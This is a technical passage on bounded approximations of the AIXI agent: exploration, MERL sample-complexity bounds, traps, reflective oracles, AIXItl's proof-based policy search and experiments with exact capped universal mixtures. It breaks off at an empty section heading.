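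A safe alternative can stop the agent from searching at all. Leike describes a class of environments in which one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown action among n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Let n be $2^{20}$ and the safe reward 0.99. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, the Bayes-optimal agent always takes the safe action. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries half of the other actions on average before it finds the best one. Over the first $2^{20}$ cycles, the Bayes-optimal agent earns about 10,500 less reward than it would by always taking the best action, and the Thompson sampler about 524,000 less. The Thompson sampler's total reward catches up only after about 52 million cycles.

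### How MERL explores

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how long an agent needs to learn an arbitrary environment from a finite list. They count the steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best it could still achieve. The sample complexity is a bound on this count that must hold with probability 1 − δ whichever environment on the list is the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

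Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible. At each step, it considers the optimal policy for each of them and finds the policy whose predicted total reward differs most between two environments on the list. If the gap is larger than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for a fixed number of steps and records the reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this exploration phase lasts about 67 steps. If the gap is smaller, all the plausible environments predict nearly the same total reward for each policy, so MERL can take the best action for the first environment on the list.

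While the true environment is on the list, its own prediction lies between the high and the low one. At least one of the two must therefore be wrong by half the gap or more. A single phase does not show which, because rewards can be random. MERL adds up the errors over many phases, counting how far the reward fell below the high prediction and how far it rose above the low one. For the true environment these errors average zero. MERL scales the errors so that none exceeds 1 and removes an environment when its sum over E phases reaches

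$$\sqrt{2E\log(E/\delta_1)}$$

where δ₁ is a small number that allows for the length of the list. For example, take a list of a million environments and a 5% risk of failure. An environment that overestimates the reward by half the maximum remains on the list for about 280 of its exploration phases, or nearly 19,000 steps.

MERL tests total rewards because it cannot rely on frequencies. Algorithms for simpler settings count how often one state follows another, but in a general environment the whole history matters, and no history occurs twice.

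### A finite but exponential bound

For a list of N environments, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the number of bad steps is at most of the order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

times logarithmic factors. A 20-bit cap allows up to $2^{20}$ environments. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expression is about $10^{11}$. An agent that acts ten times a second would take more than 300 years to go through that many steps. With the theorem's constants and logarithms, and a 5% risk of failure, the guarantee is only about $10^{21}$ steps.

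No algorithm can remove the factor N. The paper's lower bound uses N environments with N actions each, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest. This is a noisy version of the password problem, since the agent has to try every action many times to detect a small advantage. Every algorithm needs at least on the order of the expression above times log(1/δ) steps, so the upper bound is optimal for general lists up to logarithmic factors.

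Many particular lists of environments are much easier to learn. If the environments are Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, the bound for a general list grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound for specialised algorithms grows at most quadratically, because what the agent learns about one state applies to many environments at once. Programs under a length cap may also have parts in common, but on an ordinary machine they include the password environments, so the worst case still grows exponentially with l.

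The bound extends to some infinite classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If finitely many balls of radius ε cover the class, the number of balls replaces N. In a capped class, programs that behave identically therefore count only once. But two password environments are as far apart as possible, because a policy that always enters one environment's password earns the maximum there and nothing in the other.

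In general, there is no finite bound for infinite classes that no finite number of balls can cover, and there is none for the class of all computable environments. A length cap therefore makes a finite bound possible, but each extra bit can double the number of steps. Computing time is a separate obstacle, because MERL has to plan 67 steps ahead in this example, and with two actions and two possible inputs per step, there are about $10^{40}$ histories of that length.

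### Traps

A cap does not protect the agent from irreversible mistakes. Leike uses two environments from Hutter to show that no agent can guarantee a small loss in general. In both, only the first action matters. In the first environment, action α leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", where it is 1 forever. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Over m cycles, an agent that starts with α loses m units of reward in the first environment, and one that starts with β loses m units in the second. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of m/2 in each.

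Both environments have short descriptions, so almost any useful cap allows both. After one cycle the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

MERL's measure counts this loss as a single bad step. Sample complexity compares the agent with the best policy from its present history onwards, and in hell every policy earns nothing, so the agent is already optimal. Lattimore and colleagues observe that in some unrealistic classes the agent with the lowest sample complexity should enter a trap immediately, because it could never be suboptimal again. They regard this as a failure of the criterion, not of MERL. Hutter discusses a similar way of counting and considers it fairer in a sense, because the agent lacked the information to choose correctly. Counting this way is reasonable for judging how well an agent learns, but a designer who has to pay for a broken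 robot also needs to know how much reward was lost.

Stronger guarantees are possible if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed even the worst policy can switch to the optimal one and regain most of the value, and the remaining loss shrinks to zero over time. If an agent converges to optimal behaviour in such an environment, its average loss per cycle tends to zero, given a suitable discount.

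Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the horizon. Suppose a mistake puts the agent 100 steps away from any reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for less than 0.003% of its undiscounted value, so the agent's position has almost no value. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent loses about 1% of the value to the same detour. Leike notes that if the horizon keeps growing, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable as long as the agent can get from any state to any other.

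Some losses are permanent however long the agent's horizon is. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good and has no chance to learn from the mistake. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and, in some species, a protected childhood. The designer of a capped agent can program in the most important precautions, or let the agent learn first in a place without traps.

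Caution also has a drawback. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that wherever one wrong action may be final, an agent may never test the actions it fears, as happens under the dogmatic prior.

### Worlds that contain the agent

An agent may also face a copy of itself, for example as its opponent in a game. The copy's program can be short but very slow, like the program for the sequence that defeats a capped predictor, so an environment that contains the copy can easily fit under a 1,000-bit length cap.

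A copy of the agent does not fit under the time cap. In each cycle, the copy runs up to $2^l$ programs for as many as $t$ steps each, while the cap allows an environment program only $t$ steps in total. Even for $l = 20$, the copy would be about a million times too slow. Raising the time cap doesn't help, because the copy has the same cap and slows down in proportion. Hutter's AIXItl has a similar imbalance, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its bounds but it takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ time per cycle.

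If the copy behaves simply, the agent may not need to simulate it. A short, fast program can model an opponent that always makes the same move, even if the opponent did a lot of computing to choose it. The difficulty arises when each agent's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such beliefs and acts optimally given them, the players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

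Leike and colleagues give a small example of a class that contains its own best responses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each policy in the class cooperates until a certain cycle, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about this class is another policy of the same kind. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing policy isn't a simple solution, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which may also be missing from the class.

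### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, it may answer at random.

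Random answers let the oracle avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle's rules permit the random answer.

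With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle, but an algorithm can approximate one with a series of tables. Table k covers the first k questions, with answer probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and the algorithm keeps only tables that are consistent when each program runs for k steps. The answers converge, but one cannot tell at any given time how close they are to their limits.

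The 2016 paper proves that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria even if they do not know the rules of the game. Bayes-optimal agents may not converge, because they can explore too little. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and supplies the missing proof.

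The construction suggests that the time cap, more than the length cap, keeps equally powerful agents out of an agent's hypotheses. A program gets the oracle's answer in one step, so an agent that averages over all oracle programs of up to l bits should itself be a short oracle program. If l is large enough, the agent could be one of the programs it averages over. A physical agent has to compute the oracle's answers, so time is a problem again.

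Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Their oracle, the reflective universal inductor, answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture whose programs can consult the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no weight to outputs that a program never produces. However, all agents must have the same prior, and a program can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per bit, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

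An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself, it can infer that the copy will choose as it does, which makes cooperation the better choice. Meulemans and colleagues also note that universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, because the agents' programs compress well together. These universes therefore get more prior weight, and a length cap can exclude universes with dissimilar agents entirely. If each agent takes 300 bits and the cap is 500, a universe with two copies of one agent may fit, but a universe with two unrelated agents does not.

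### A world that is always larger

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the limit on an agent's size as a consequence of the agent being part of its world. It models the agent as a machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow one simple local rule. The agent occupies a finite number of cells, and the world around it has infinitely many possible states. Whatever the agent's size, there are patterns of behaviour it cannot produce.

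The paper proposes a goal for such an agent called interactivity, which is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the past. Interactivity is high when the behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal for a practical version of this goal based on prediction errors. The proof does not cover agents that maximise an ordinary reward. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and those with more layers reached higher levels, while the performance of standard nonlinear networks collapsed.

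A capped Bayesian agent never formally stops learning, but it can become very slow to switch the model it favors. Suppose model A predicts better than model B by 0.1 bits per cycle for 10,000 cycles. A's weight then exceeds B's by a factor of $2^{1000}$. If the world changes and B becomes better by the same margin, the agent needs another 10,000 cycles before it gives B more weight. An uncapped mixture could learn a longer model that includes the change, but that model may exceed the cap.

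### When the true environment is missing

If every program for the true environment is longer than the cap, a Bayesian agent generally settles on the short model that best predicts the histories it visits. That model can be completely wrong about actions the agent has not tried. Leike proves that even when the class contains the true environment, a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy but not necessarily that of other policies. If the class does not contain the true environment, the agent's experience with one action can mislead it about another.

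Suppose there are two levers, which pay 1 or nothing at random, and the cap leaves room for only two models.

| | Chance that lever A pays | Chance that lever B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 90% |
| True environment | 60% | 90% |

Both models start with equal weight, and only lever A works for the first 100 cycles. Each pull of A favours model 1 by 0.28 bits on average, so after 100 pulls the odds are typically about 200 million to one in favour of model 1. When lever B starts to work, the agent expects it to give a reward 20% of the time and stays with A. It loses 0.3 units of reward per cycle from then on, even though its predictions about A are exactly right.

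Thompson sampling would not help, because it would choose model 2 only about once in 200 million draws, and even less often as the agent keeps pulling A. If the true environment were in the class with even 1% of model 1's weight, pulling A would not change the ratio of their weights, because the two would agree about A. Thompson sampling would then draw the true environment about once in a hundred times, and the agent would discover that B is better.

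Occasional random actions do not correct the agent's beliefs either. A pull of B favours model 2 by 1.65 bits on average, but every pull of A favours model 1 by 0.28 bits. The agent would have to pull B more than 14% of the time for the evidence to favour model 2 overall. MERL would do better in this example because it deliberately tests the lever for which the models' predictions differ most. But it has no guarantee when the true environment is not among its models, and in other cases it could eliminate every model and have no rule left for choosing an action.

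An agent can make a similar mistake about other agents. Suppose its opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat, but in all of the agent's models the opponent's moves do not depend on the agent's. While the agent cooperates, the model "always cooperates" fits the data perfectly, and the best response to that model is to defect. Once the agent defects, the opponent does too, and the data fit a model in which the opponent cooperates for a while and then defects forever. The agent keeps defecting and predicts every move correctly, although cooperating again would restore the higher reward of mutual cooperation.

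Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a capped agent is acting well. In the example with two levers, the designer can find the error by having the agent pull each lever a few dozen times and comparing the average reward with the prediction for that lever. Lever B gives a reward about 90% of the time instead of the predicted 20%, which is obvious after 20 or 30 pulls. This test is safe only if trying an unfamiliar action cannot lead into a trap.

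## AIXItl: bounds on length, time and proofs

An agent with two models and two levers can quickly work out its best action, but even a 20-bit cap can leave an agent with a million programs to consider. The agent must still choose one action per cycle within a known time. Hutter's 2003 chapter describes two ways to do this. One runs AIXI on a capped mixture. The other, AIXItl, searches for policies with a proof about their own value estimates.

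### Running AIXI on a capped mixture

The direct method puts the mixture with caps on program length and running time into AIXI's formula. Each cycle takes time of the order of $(|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{X}|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$, because the agent runs up to $2^l$ models, for up to $t$ steps each, on every possible future up to its horizon $h$.

An agent that already knew the environment and planned by the same brute force would need about $(|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{X}|)^h\cdot t$ steps. Not knowing the environment multiplies this by $2^l$, or about a million for a 20-bit cap. Hutter expects the agent without this knowledge to outperform every brute-force planner that uses a single model within the caps.

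He objects that brute-force planners set a very low standard. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining $30^8$, or about 660 billion, lines of play. With a million models, the agent needs about $7\times10^{17}$ evaluations to choose a single move. If the only reward is for winning, it still has no reason to prefer one move to another unless the game can end within those four moves. A short program that follows the textbook method for checkmating with a king and a rook does much better. That mate can take 16 moves even with perfect play, which is far too deep for an agent that searches every line.

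The direct method also restarts its calculations in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting system works that way. His shorter paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes the approximation from computable versions of the mixture as crude.

The chess objection does not apply to a predictor. With a one-step horizon and only two possible bits, choosing a prediction takes at most about twice as long as computing the probability of one bit. The direct method is then a reasonable way to use a capped mixture, apart from the factor of $2^l$.

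### Policies that estimate their own value

AIXItl searches among complete policies. A policy can use any method, such as textbook endgame play or a search of only the promising moves, and it can store intermediate results for later cycles. Since nobody can compute a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture, Hutter has each policy output an action and a rating $w_k$ of its own value in every cycle.

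Without a check on these claims, the agent would simply follow whichever program printed the largest number. Hutter requires that for every cycle k and every possible history

$$w_k \le V_k(p)$$

where $V_k(p)$ is the true value of policy p from cycle k to the horizon. He calls this condition valid approximation and writes it VA(p). A policy may claim too little but never too much, and AIXItl accepts it only if there is a formal proof of VA(p).

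An uncomputable value can have a provable lower bound because the value is a sum of nonnegative terms. A policy can search for environment programs that reproduce the history, compute the reward it would get in each, and add up the weighted rewards. Environments it has not found can only increase the total. For example, a policy that has found one such program, 30 bits long, in which it would earn 10 units of reward can claim $10\cdot 2^{-30}$, or about nine billionths. The absolute size of the number does not matter, because the agent only compares it with other claims.

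A proof of VA(p) for such a policy only has to show that the policy never claims more than it has added up. Hutter also suggests policies that check their claim in every cycle and output zero if they cannot confirm it. He shows that provably valid claims can come arbitrarily close to the best value any policy could achieve. To do this, a policy runs a procedure that approximates the best value from below, stops it after i steps, and outputs the value and action found so far. For any history, the claim approaches the best value as i increases.

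The method requires nonnegative rewards. If rewards could be negative, an environment the policy had not found could reduce the total, and even a claim of zero might be too high. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, notes that AIXI itself does not need this restriction.

### The algorithm

The designer sets the length cap l, the time cap t and a third bound, $l_P$, which limits the length of proofs in bits. AIXItl then prepares its set of policies:

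1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep every program for which there is a proof.
2. Delete all programs longer than l bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not produced its claim and action after t steps in some cycle, the timer outputs a claim of zero and an arbitrary action.

After this setup, AIXItl repeats three steps in every cycle:

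4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, each continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
5. Find the program with the highest claim and take its action.
6. Receive the next observation and reward, and add them to the history.

The history contains the actions that AIXItl took, which may differ from those a particular program would have output. AIXItl keeps programs whose actions differ in the set, because one of them may output the best action later.

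In the capped mixture, all the models contribute to every decision, whereas in AIXItl each decision comes from a single policy. The claims are easy to compare because each is a finite number that a program has written out, so AIXItl avoids the problem that ties cause for AIXI.

### One cycle with three policies

Suppose three policies have passed the setup. Ten cycles remain, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment programs that fit the history have a total weight of 0.1, so no policy can have a value above 1.

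| Policy | Action | Claim it computes | True value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.30 | 0.32 | Less than t |
| B | Right | 0.12 | 0.70 | Less than t |
| C | Wait | 0.50 | 0.55 | More than t |

The timer stops C and replaces its claim with zero, so A has the highest claim and AIXItl goes left. Going right and continuing with B would be worth more than twice as much, but B could not establish this in time.

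In the next cycle, all three programs receive the new observation and reward. B still has its earlier results and may now prove a higher value and take over. But its new claim can't be compared with the 0.30 from the previous cycle. The new observation rules out some environments, and Hutter does not rescale the remaining weights, so the values of all policies tend to shrink over time.

A fourth program that always claimed a value of 1 would not have passed the setup, because its claim would be false for some histories and a sound proof system does not prove false statements.

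### The optimality theorem and its costs

Hutter compares policies by their claims. He calls policy p effectively at least as intelligent as policy p′ if p's claim is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and for every history. His theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every policy that

- has a program of at most l bits,
- takes at most t steps per cycle, and
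- has a proof of VA(p) of at most $l_P$ bits.

The proof is short. Any such policy is in AIXItl's set, and AIXItl always uses the highest claim in the set.

The theorem therefore compares claimed values, and a high claim is only indirect evidence of a high reward. In the example, AIXItl ranks above B in that cycle because it claims 0.30 and B claims 0.12, even though B's true value is 0.70.

The theorem also gives the computing resources required. The last column of this table uses l = 20, t = 1,000,000 steps and $l_P$ = 1,000 bits, and ignores constant factors.

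| | Order of growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$ | 34 bits, plus fixed code |
| Setup, once | $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ | $10^{307}$ steps |
| Each cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ | $10^{12}$ steps |

A computer that performs $10^{15}$ steps per second would complete a cycle in a millisecond, but the setup would take $10^{292}$ seconds. The agent would have to run for about $10^{295}$ cycles to spend as much time acting as it spent on setup. Even with $l_P = 100$, the setup would take about 400 billion years. And 100 bits are almost certainly too few to write down VA(p), let alone prove it, because the statement must include a definition of the universal machine.

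The proof cap $l_P$ also depends on the length cap $l$, because a proof about a program has to include that program. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, so allowing 1,000-bit policies would require proofs much longer than 1,000 bits. Each extra bit of $l_P$ doubles the setup time.

Hutter suggests replacing the exhaustive search with cleverer methods, such as advanced theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He also mentions another of his algorithms, which removes the factor of $2^l$ from the computation time per cycle but takes even longer to set up.

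### The cap applies to policies, not environments

Many descriptions of AIXItl confuse it with the direct method. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry defines it as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t. Katayama writes that AIXItl limits the description length of the environment and stops each candidate environment program after a fixed time. Katayama proposes an agent without these limits. A commenter on the forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* writes that AIXItl's prior rules out any universe with a program longer than l.

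In Hutter's algorithm, l and t apply only to policies. The value that limits the policies' claims is a sum over environment programs of any length and any running time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) correctly notes that Hutter considers bounds on environment models as well as on the agent's policies. The two kinds of bound are easy to confuse because Hutter's chapter presents them one after the other and uses the same symbols for both.

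Katayama objects that a limit on program length may be a problem in a universe of unknown size. This is a good objection to running AIXI on a capped mixture, which gives no weight to environments whose programs exceed the cap. AIXItl can still do well in such an environment if a short policy does well there and has a provably high enough value.

For example, after 10,000 random coin tosses, almost certainly no program on a capped list of deterministic environment programs still fits the observations. But a policy of a few hundred bits can construct programs that do fit by copying the observed tosses into them, and base its claim on their combined weight. That claim will be extremely small, but so will the claims of all the other policies.

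Slow environments also remain in the sum. Hutter gives the example of the digits of π, which can be computed by a short, slow program or a longer, faster one. If a policy can prove that the two programs always agree, it can calculate its reward with the fast program and still count the slow program's weight, which is greater because that program is shorter, without running it.

A cap on policies causes different failures. Suppose the environment gives a reward for the prime factors of a 600-digit number that a simple rule generates. The environment's program can be short and fast, since it only has to multiply the agent's answers and compare the result with the number. With a long enough horizon, AIXI on a capped mixture would find the factors, because its planning covers every possible answer. AIXItl needs a policy that gives the factors within t steps per cycle. Unless someone finds a fast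 method of factoring, that policy has to store the smaller factor, which can take about 1,000 bits. In theory, AIXItl could find the factors during its setup, but no practical setup time would be long enough. Hutter makes a related point about encrypted messages.

The length cap applies only to a policy's initial program, not to what it learns later. A short program can eventually find even a very long password by trying every password in turn, and then repeat the one that works. But a policy's l bits must also include the code that calculates its claim. With l = 20, an ordinary machine would almost certainly leave too little room for this code, so only trivial policies with claims of zero would remain.

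### Good policies that AIXItl may not use

AIXItl outperforms only policies that can justify their actions with a high claim. Hutter accepts that some policies might choose well quickly but take far too long to prove it. He doubts that a sophisticated policy could find good actions without some justification, but the justification may not give a lower bound on the policy's value. For example, a neural network trained to play Go can estimate its chance of winning, but there is usually no proof that the estimate is not too high. A policy that used this network might have to claim a value of zero, and AIXItl would then prefer a much worse player with a small proven value.

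The setup also discards a policy whose claims are valid if they have no proof or if their shortest proof is longer than $l_P$. The designer can make a proof easier to find by adding a routine that checks each claim and outputs zero if the check fails. This routine uses some of the l bits and t steps, so the policy's claims may be lower.

Another difficulty is that AIXItl can switch to a different policy in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player, whose plan may be hard to continue. Changing players between games is usually harmless, so he expects few problems when the agent's task consists of separate episodes.

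In a single long task, switching between policies can make even a proven claim misleading. Suppose policy A claims 0.30 because it would go left now and collect a reward in the next cycle. In that cycle, A would still collect the reward, but its calculation takes too long, so it claims zero. Another policy then takes over with a claim of 0.01 and moves away from the reward. A's claim of 0.30 was valid for an agent that followed A throughout, but AIXItl switched policies. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares only the claims in each cycle.

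The timer can cause a similar failure. The proof of VA(p) is about the program without a timer, so a claim may depend on later actions that take more than t steps to compute. The timer replaces these actions with arbitrary ones. A designer can prevent this by requiring the proof to cover the program with its timer.

### The Gödel prior

Leike constructs a universal machine on which AIXItl has no policies, whatever its caps. The construction is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Leike has AIXItl search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

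The new machine works like an ordinary one, except that in cycle k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a claim of 2, whatever program it is running. Otherwise, it runs the program as usual. Because Leike scales the rewards so that no policy's value can exceed 1, a claim of 2 is always too high.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds a contradiction, and the new machine always gives the same output as the ordinary one. But a proof of VA(p) has to cover every cycle, so it would show that the machine never outputs a claim of 2, and therefore that its search never finds a contradiction. Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So no program passes the setup, and AIXItl takes no action.

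Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent would remove this obstacle. But Leike's argument works for any system that cannot prove its own consistency, so one could then build another machine that searches for contradictions in the larger system. It is therefore safer to choose the universal machine first and the axioms afterwards.

A limited lifetime also helps. For any particular k, Peano arithmetic can prove that the two machines agree in cycle k, because the proof only has to cover k steps of the search. If the agent runs for a known number of cycles, the designer can require valid claims only for those cycles. But the proofs may get longer as the lifetime increases, and may exceed $l_P$.

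AIXI with a capped mixture needs no proofs, so the Gödel prior affects it only by using up some computing time. The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior can mislead both this agent and AIXItl. Leike regards AIXItl's formal system as one more thing that can go wrong.

The Gödel prior also affects whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as l, t and $l_P$ grow. Hutter expects it to "in some sense". On a machine where the necessary proofs exist, this is plausible for any given history, because the highest proven claim approaches the best possible value and the policy AIXItl follows has at least the value it claims. On Leike's machine, raising the caps makes no difference, because the set of policies stays empty.

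Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation to AIXI. A simpler method is to run the limit-computable agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and to use its latest choice when time runs out. This requires no proofs, but nothing shows how good that choice is, whereas AIXItl has a proven lower bound on the value of the policy it selects. With a fixed computing budget, the simpler method also has time to run only finitely many programs, which limits the environments it can take into account.

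## What small caps have shown in experiments

AIXItl's setup would take longer than the age of the universe even with very short proofs, so experiments have tested simpler capped learners. The most exact experiment is in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, by Luan Ozelim and Hector Zenil. They used a language small enough to run every program up to the cap and compute the capped mixture's predictions without approximation. Earlier experiments sampled programs at random or capped the learner's memory instead.

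### Every program of up to 13 instructions

The language has five instructions, which act on a tape of bits. Three of them move left, move right, and flip the current bit. The other two are an opening and a closing bracket, which repeat the instructions between them while the current bit is 1. The tape holds the input at the start, and the output is the stretch of tape the program visited. For example, the program "right, flip, left" turns the input 10 into 11. Each program can run for at most 1,024 steps on a tape of 128 cells.

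Ozelim and Zenil write programs in a code with six symbols, one for each instruction and one for the end of the program. A program of L instructions therefore takes

$$\ell(L)=\lceil (L+1)\log_2 6\rceil$$

bits and has a weight of $2^{-\ell(L)}$. Counting the programs with balanced brackets gives the total weight at each length.

| Instructions | Bits per program | Valid programs | Share of weight |
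|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 32.2% |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 11 | 36 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 13 | 137 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 543 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 19 | 2,219 | 2.9% |
| 7 to 13 | 21 to 37 | 86,208,935 | 8.8% |

The 2,948 programs of up to six instructions hold about 91% of the weight, and the other 86.2 million share the remaining 9%.

The tape contains only zeros apart from the input, so short programs tend to print zeros. The mixture gave the first output bit a probability of only 0.278 of being a 1. To remove this bias, Ozelim and Zenil put one extra bit in front of every program. If it is a 1, the machine inverts all the input bits before running the program and all the output bits afterwards. The probability of output s for input x becomes

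$$\tfrac12\left[P(s\mid x)+P(\bar s\mid \bar x)\right]$$

where a bar means that every bit is inverted. With the extra bit, a six-instruction program takes exactly 20 bits and a 13-instruction program takes 38.

The change also made the results less specific to this machine. For strings of up to 12 bits, the correlation between its complexity estimates and published estimates from small Turing machines rose from about 0.8 to at least 0.91.

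### Where the lost weight goes

Programs that do not halt within the limits hold 6.2% of the weight. Their share grows with program length, from zero for programs of one instruction to 24% for programs of 13. Programs of more than 13 instructions would add only 1.4% to the total weight, so a longer cap would recover little, and much of that would belong to programs that don't halt.

Rounding the code lengths up to whole bits gives the programs of 14 instructions slightly more total weight than those of 13, so the cap falls just before a heavier group. Ozelim and Zenil recommend the unrounded weight $6^{-(L+1)}$ for future versions.

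They also treat the non-halting programs differently from task to task. They drop these programs and rescale the rest when the predictor sees pairs of inputs and outputs, but when it sees one output bit by bit, they count the missing weight as a prediction that the output has ended. Some tasks also penalize running time, adding 5 bits for a program that halts after four steps and 17 for one that takes 1,024. Two learners with the same length cap can therefore make different predictions.

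### How quickly the capped mixture learns

In the first test, Ozelim and Zenil drew hidden programs of at most six instructions from the mixture's own prior. The predictor received examples of a program's inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. The programs have only 683 distinct behaviours on inputs of up to four bits. The mixture's average loss, measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct output, fell from 3.99 bits before any examples to about 0.01 bits after eight, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99%.

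No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the mixture on tasks drawn from this prior. Two simple rules were tested against it. Predicting from the frequencies of the outputs seen so far gave a loss 2.2 bits higher than the mixture's after 12 examples, and copying the output of the most similar input gave a loss about 13 bits higher. The task is small, though, since identifying one of 683 equally likely behaviours would take only 9.4 bits.

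Raising the cap made little difference to the predictions. For 120 tasks whose hidden programs had at most six instructions, Ozelim and Zenil compared a mixture over programs of that size with one over all programs of up to 13 instructions. The two mixtures had the same most likely answer 98% of the time. The average distance between their predictions was 0.028 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 0.002 bits of this came from the higher cap. The rest came from a change in the weighting, which no longer penalized running time.

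This comparison does not show how a mixture capped at six instructions would handle a hidden program of seven. The study's harder tasks, which have hidden programs of five to nine instructions, could be used to test this.

Even an exact mixture can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose the true program has 20% of the weight, a second program with 50% predicts the same answer, and a third with 30% predicts a wrong one. If the next example rules out the second program, the wrong answer has 60% of the remaining weight. In 480 tasks, the mixture switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 406 times and from the correct answer to a wrong one 46 times. All 46 of these reversals happened at the first or second example, and the mixture later corrected them. Its eventual success is partly due to selection, because Ozelim and Zenil kept only tasks that the mixture solved by the last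 example.

### When the data do not match the prior

In another set of tasks, the predictor receives a program's output one bit at a time. At each step it gives probabilities for a 0, a 1 or the end of the output. Random draws from the prior would produce mostly short, simple outputs, so Ozelim and Zenil chose equal numbers from each of several levels of length and complexity.

On these tasks, the exact mixture did worse than a predictor that always gave the three possibilities equal probability. The mixture's average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the simple predictor. One reason is that all the selected outputs had at least three bits, while the mixture put much of its probability on shorter ones. After one bit, it gave the end of the output an average probability of 37%, and after two bits, 82%.

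Each of these outputs comes from a program under the cap, so the mixture's guarantee still holds. But the guarantee is no help with data this short, because it allows a loss of up to 38 bits, plus any penalty for running time, and an average output has only 6.5 symbols, including the end symbol. The mixture loses about 17 bits on such an output, and the simple predictor loses about 10.

Ozelim and Zenil describe their mixture as optimal only for its declared prior, not for the tasks they selected. They note that the invariance theorem gives no useful bound at this scale, because their longest programs are only about as long as a plausible compiler constant.

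### The comparison with language models

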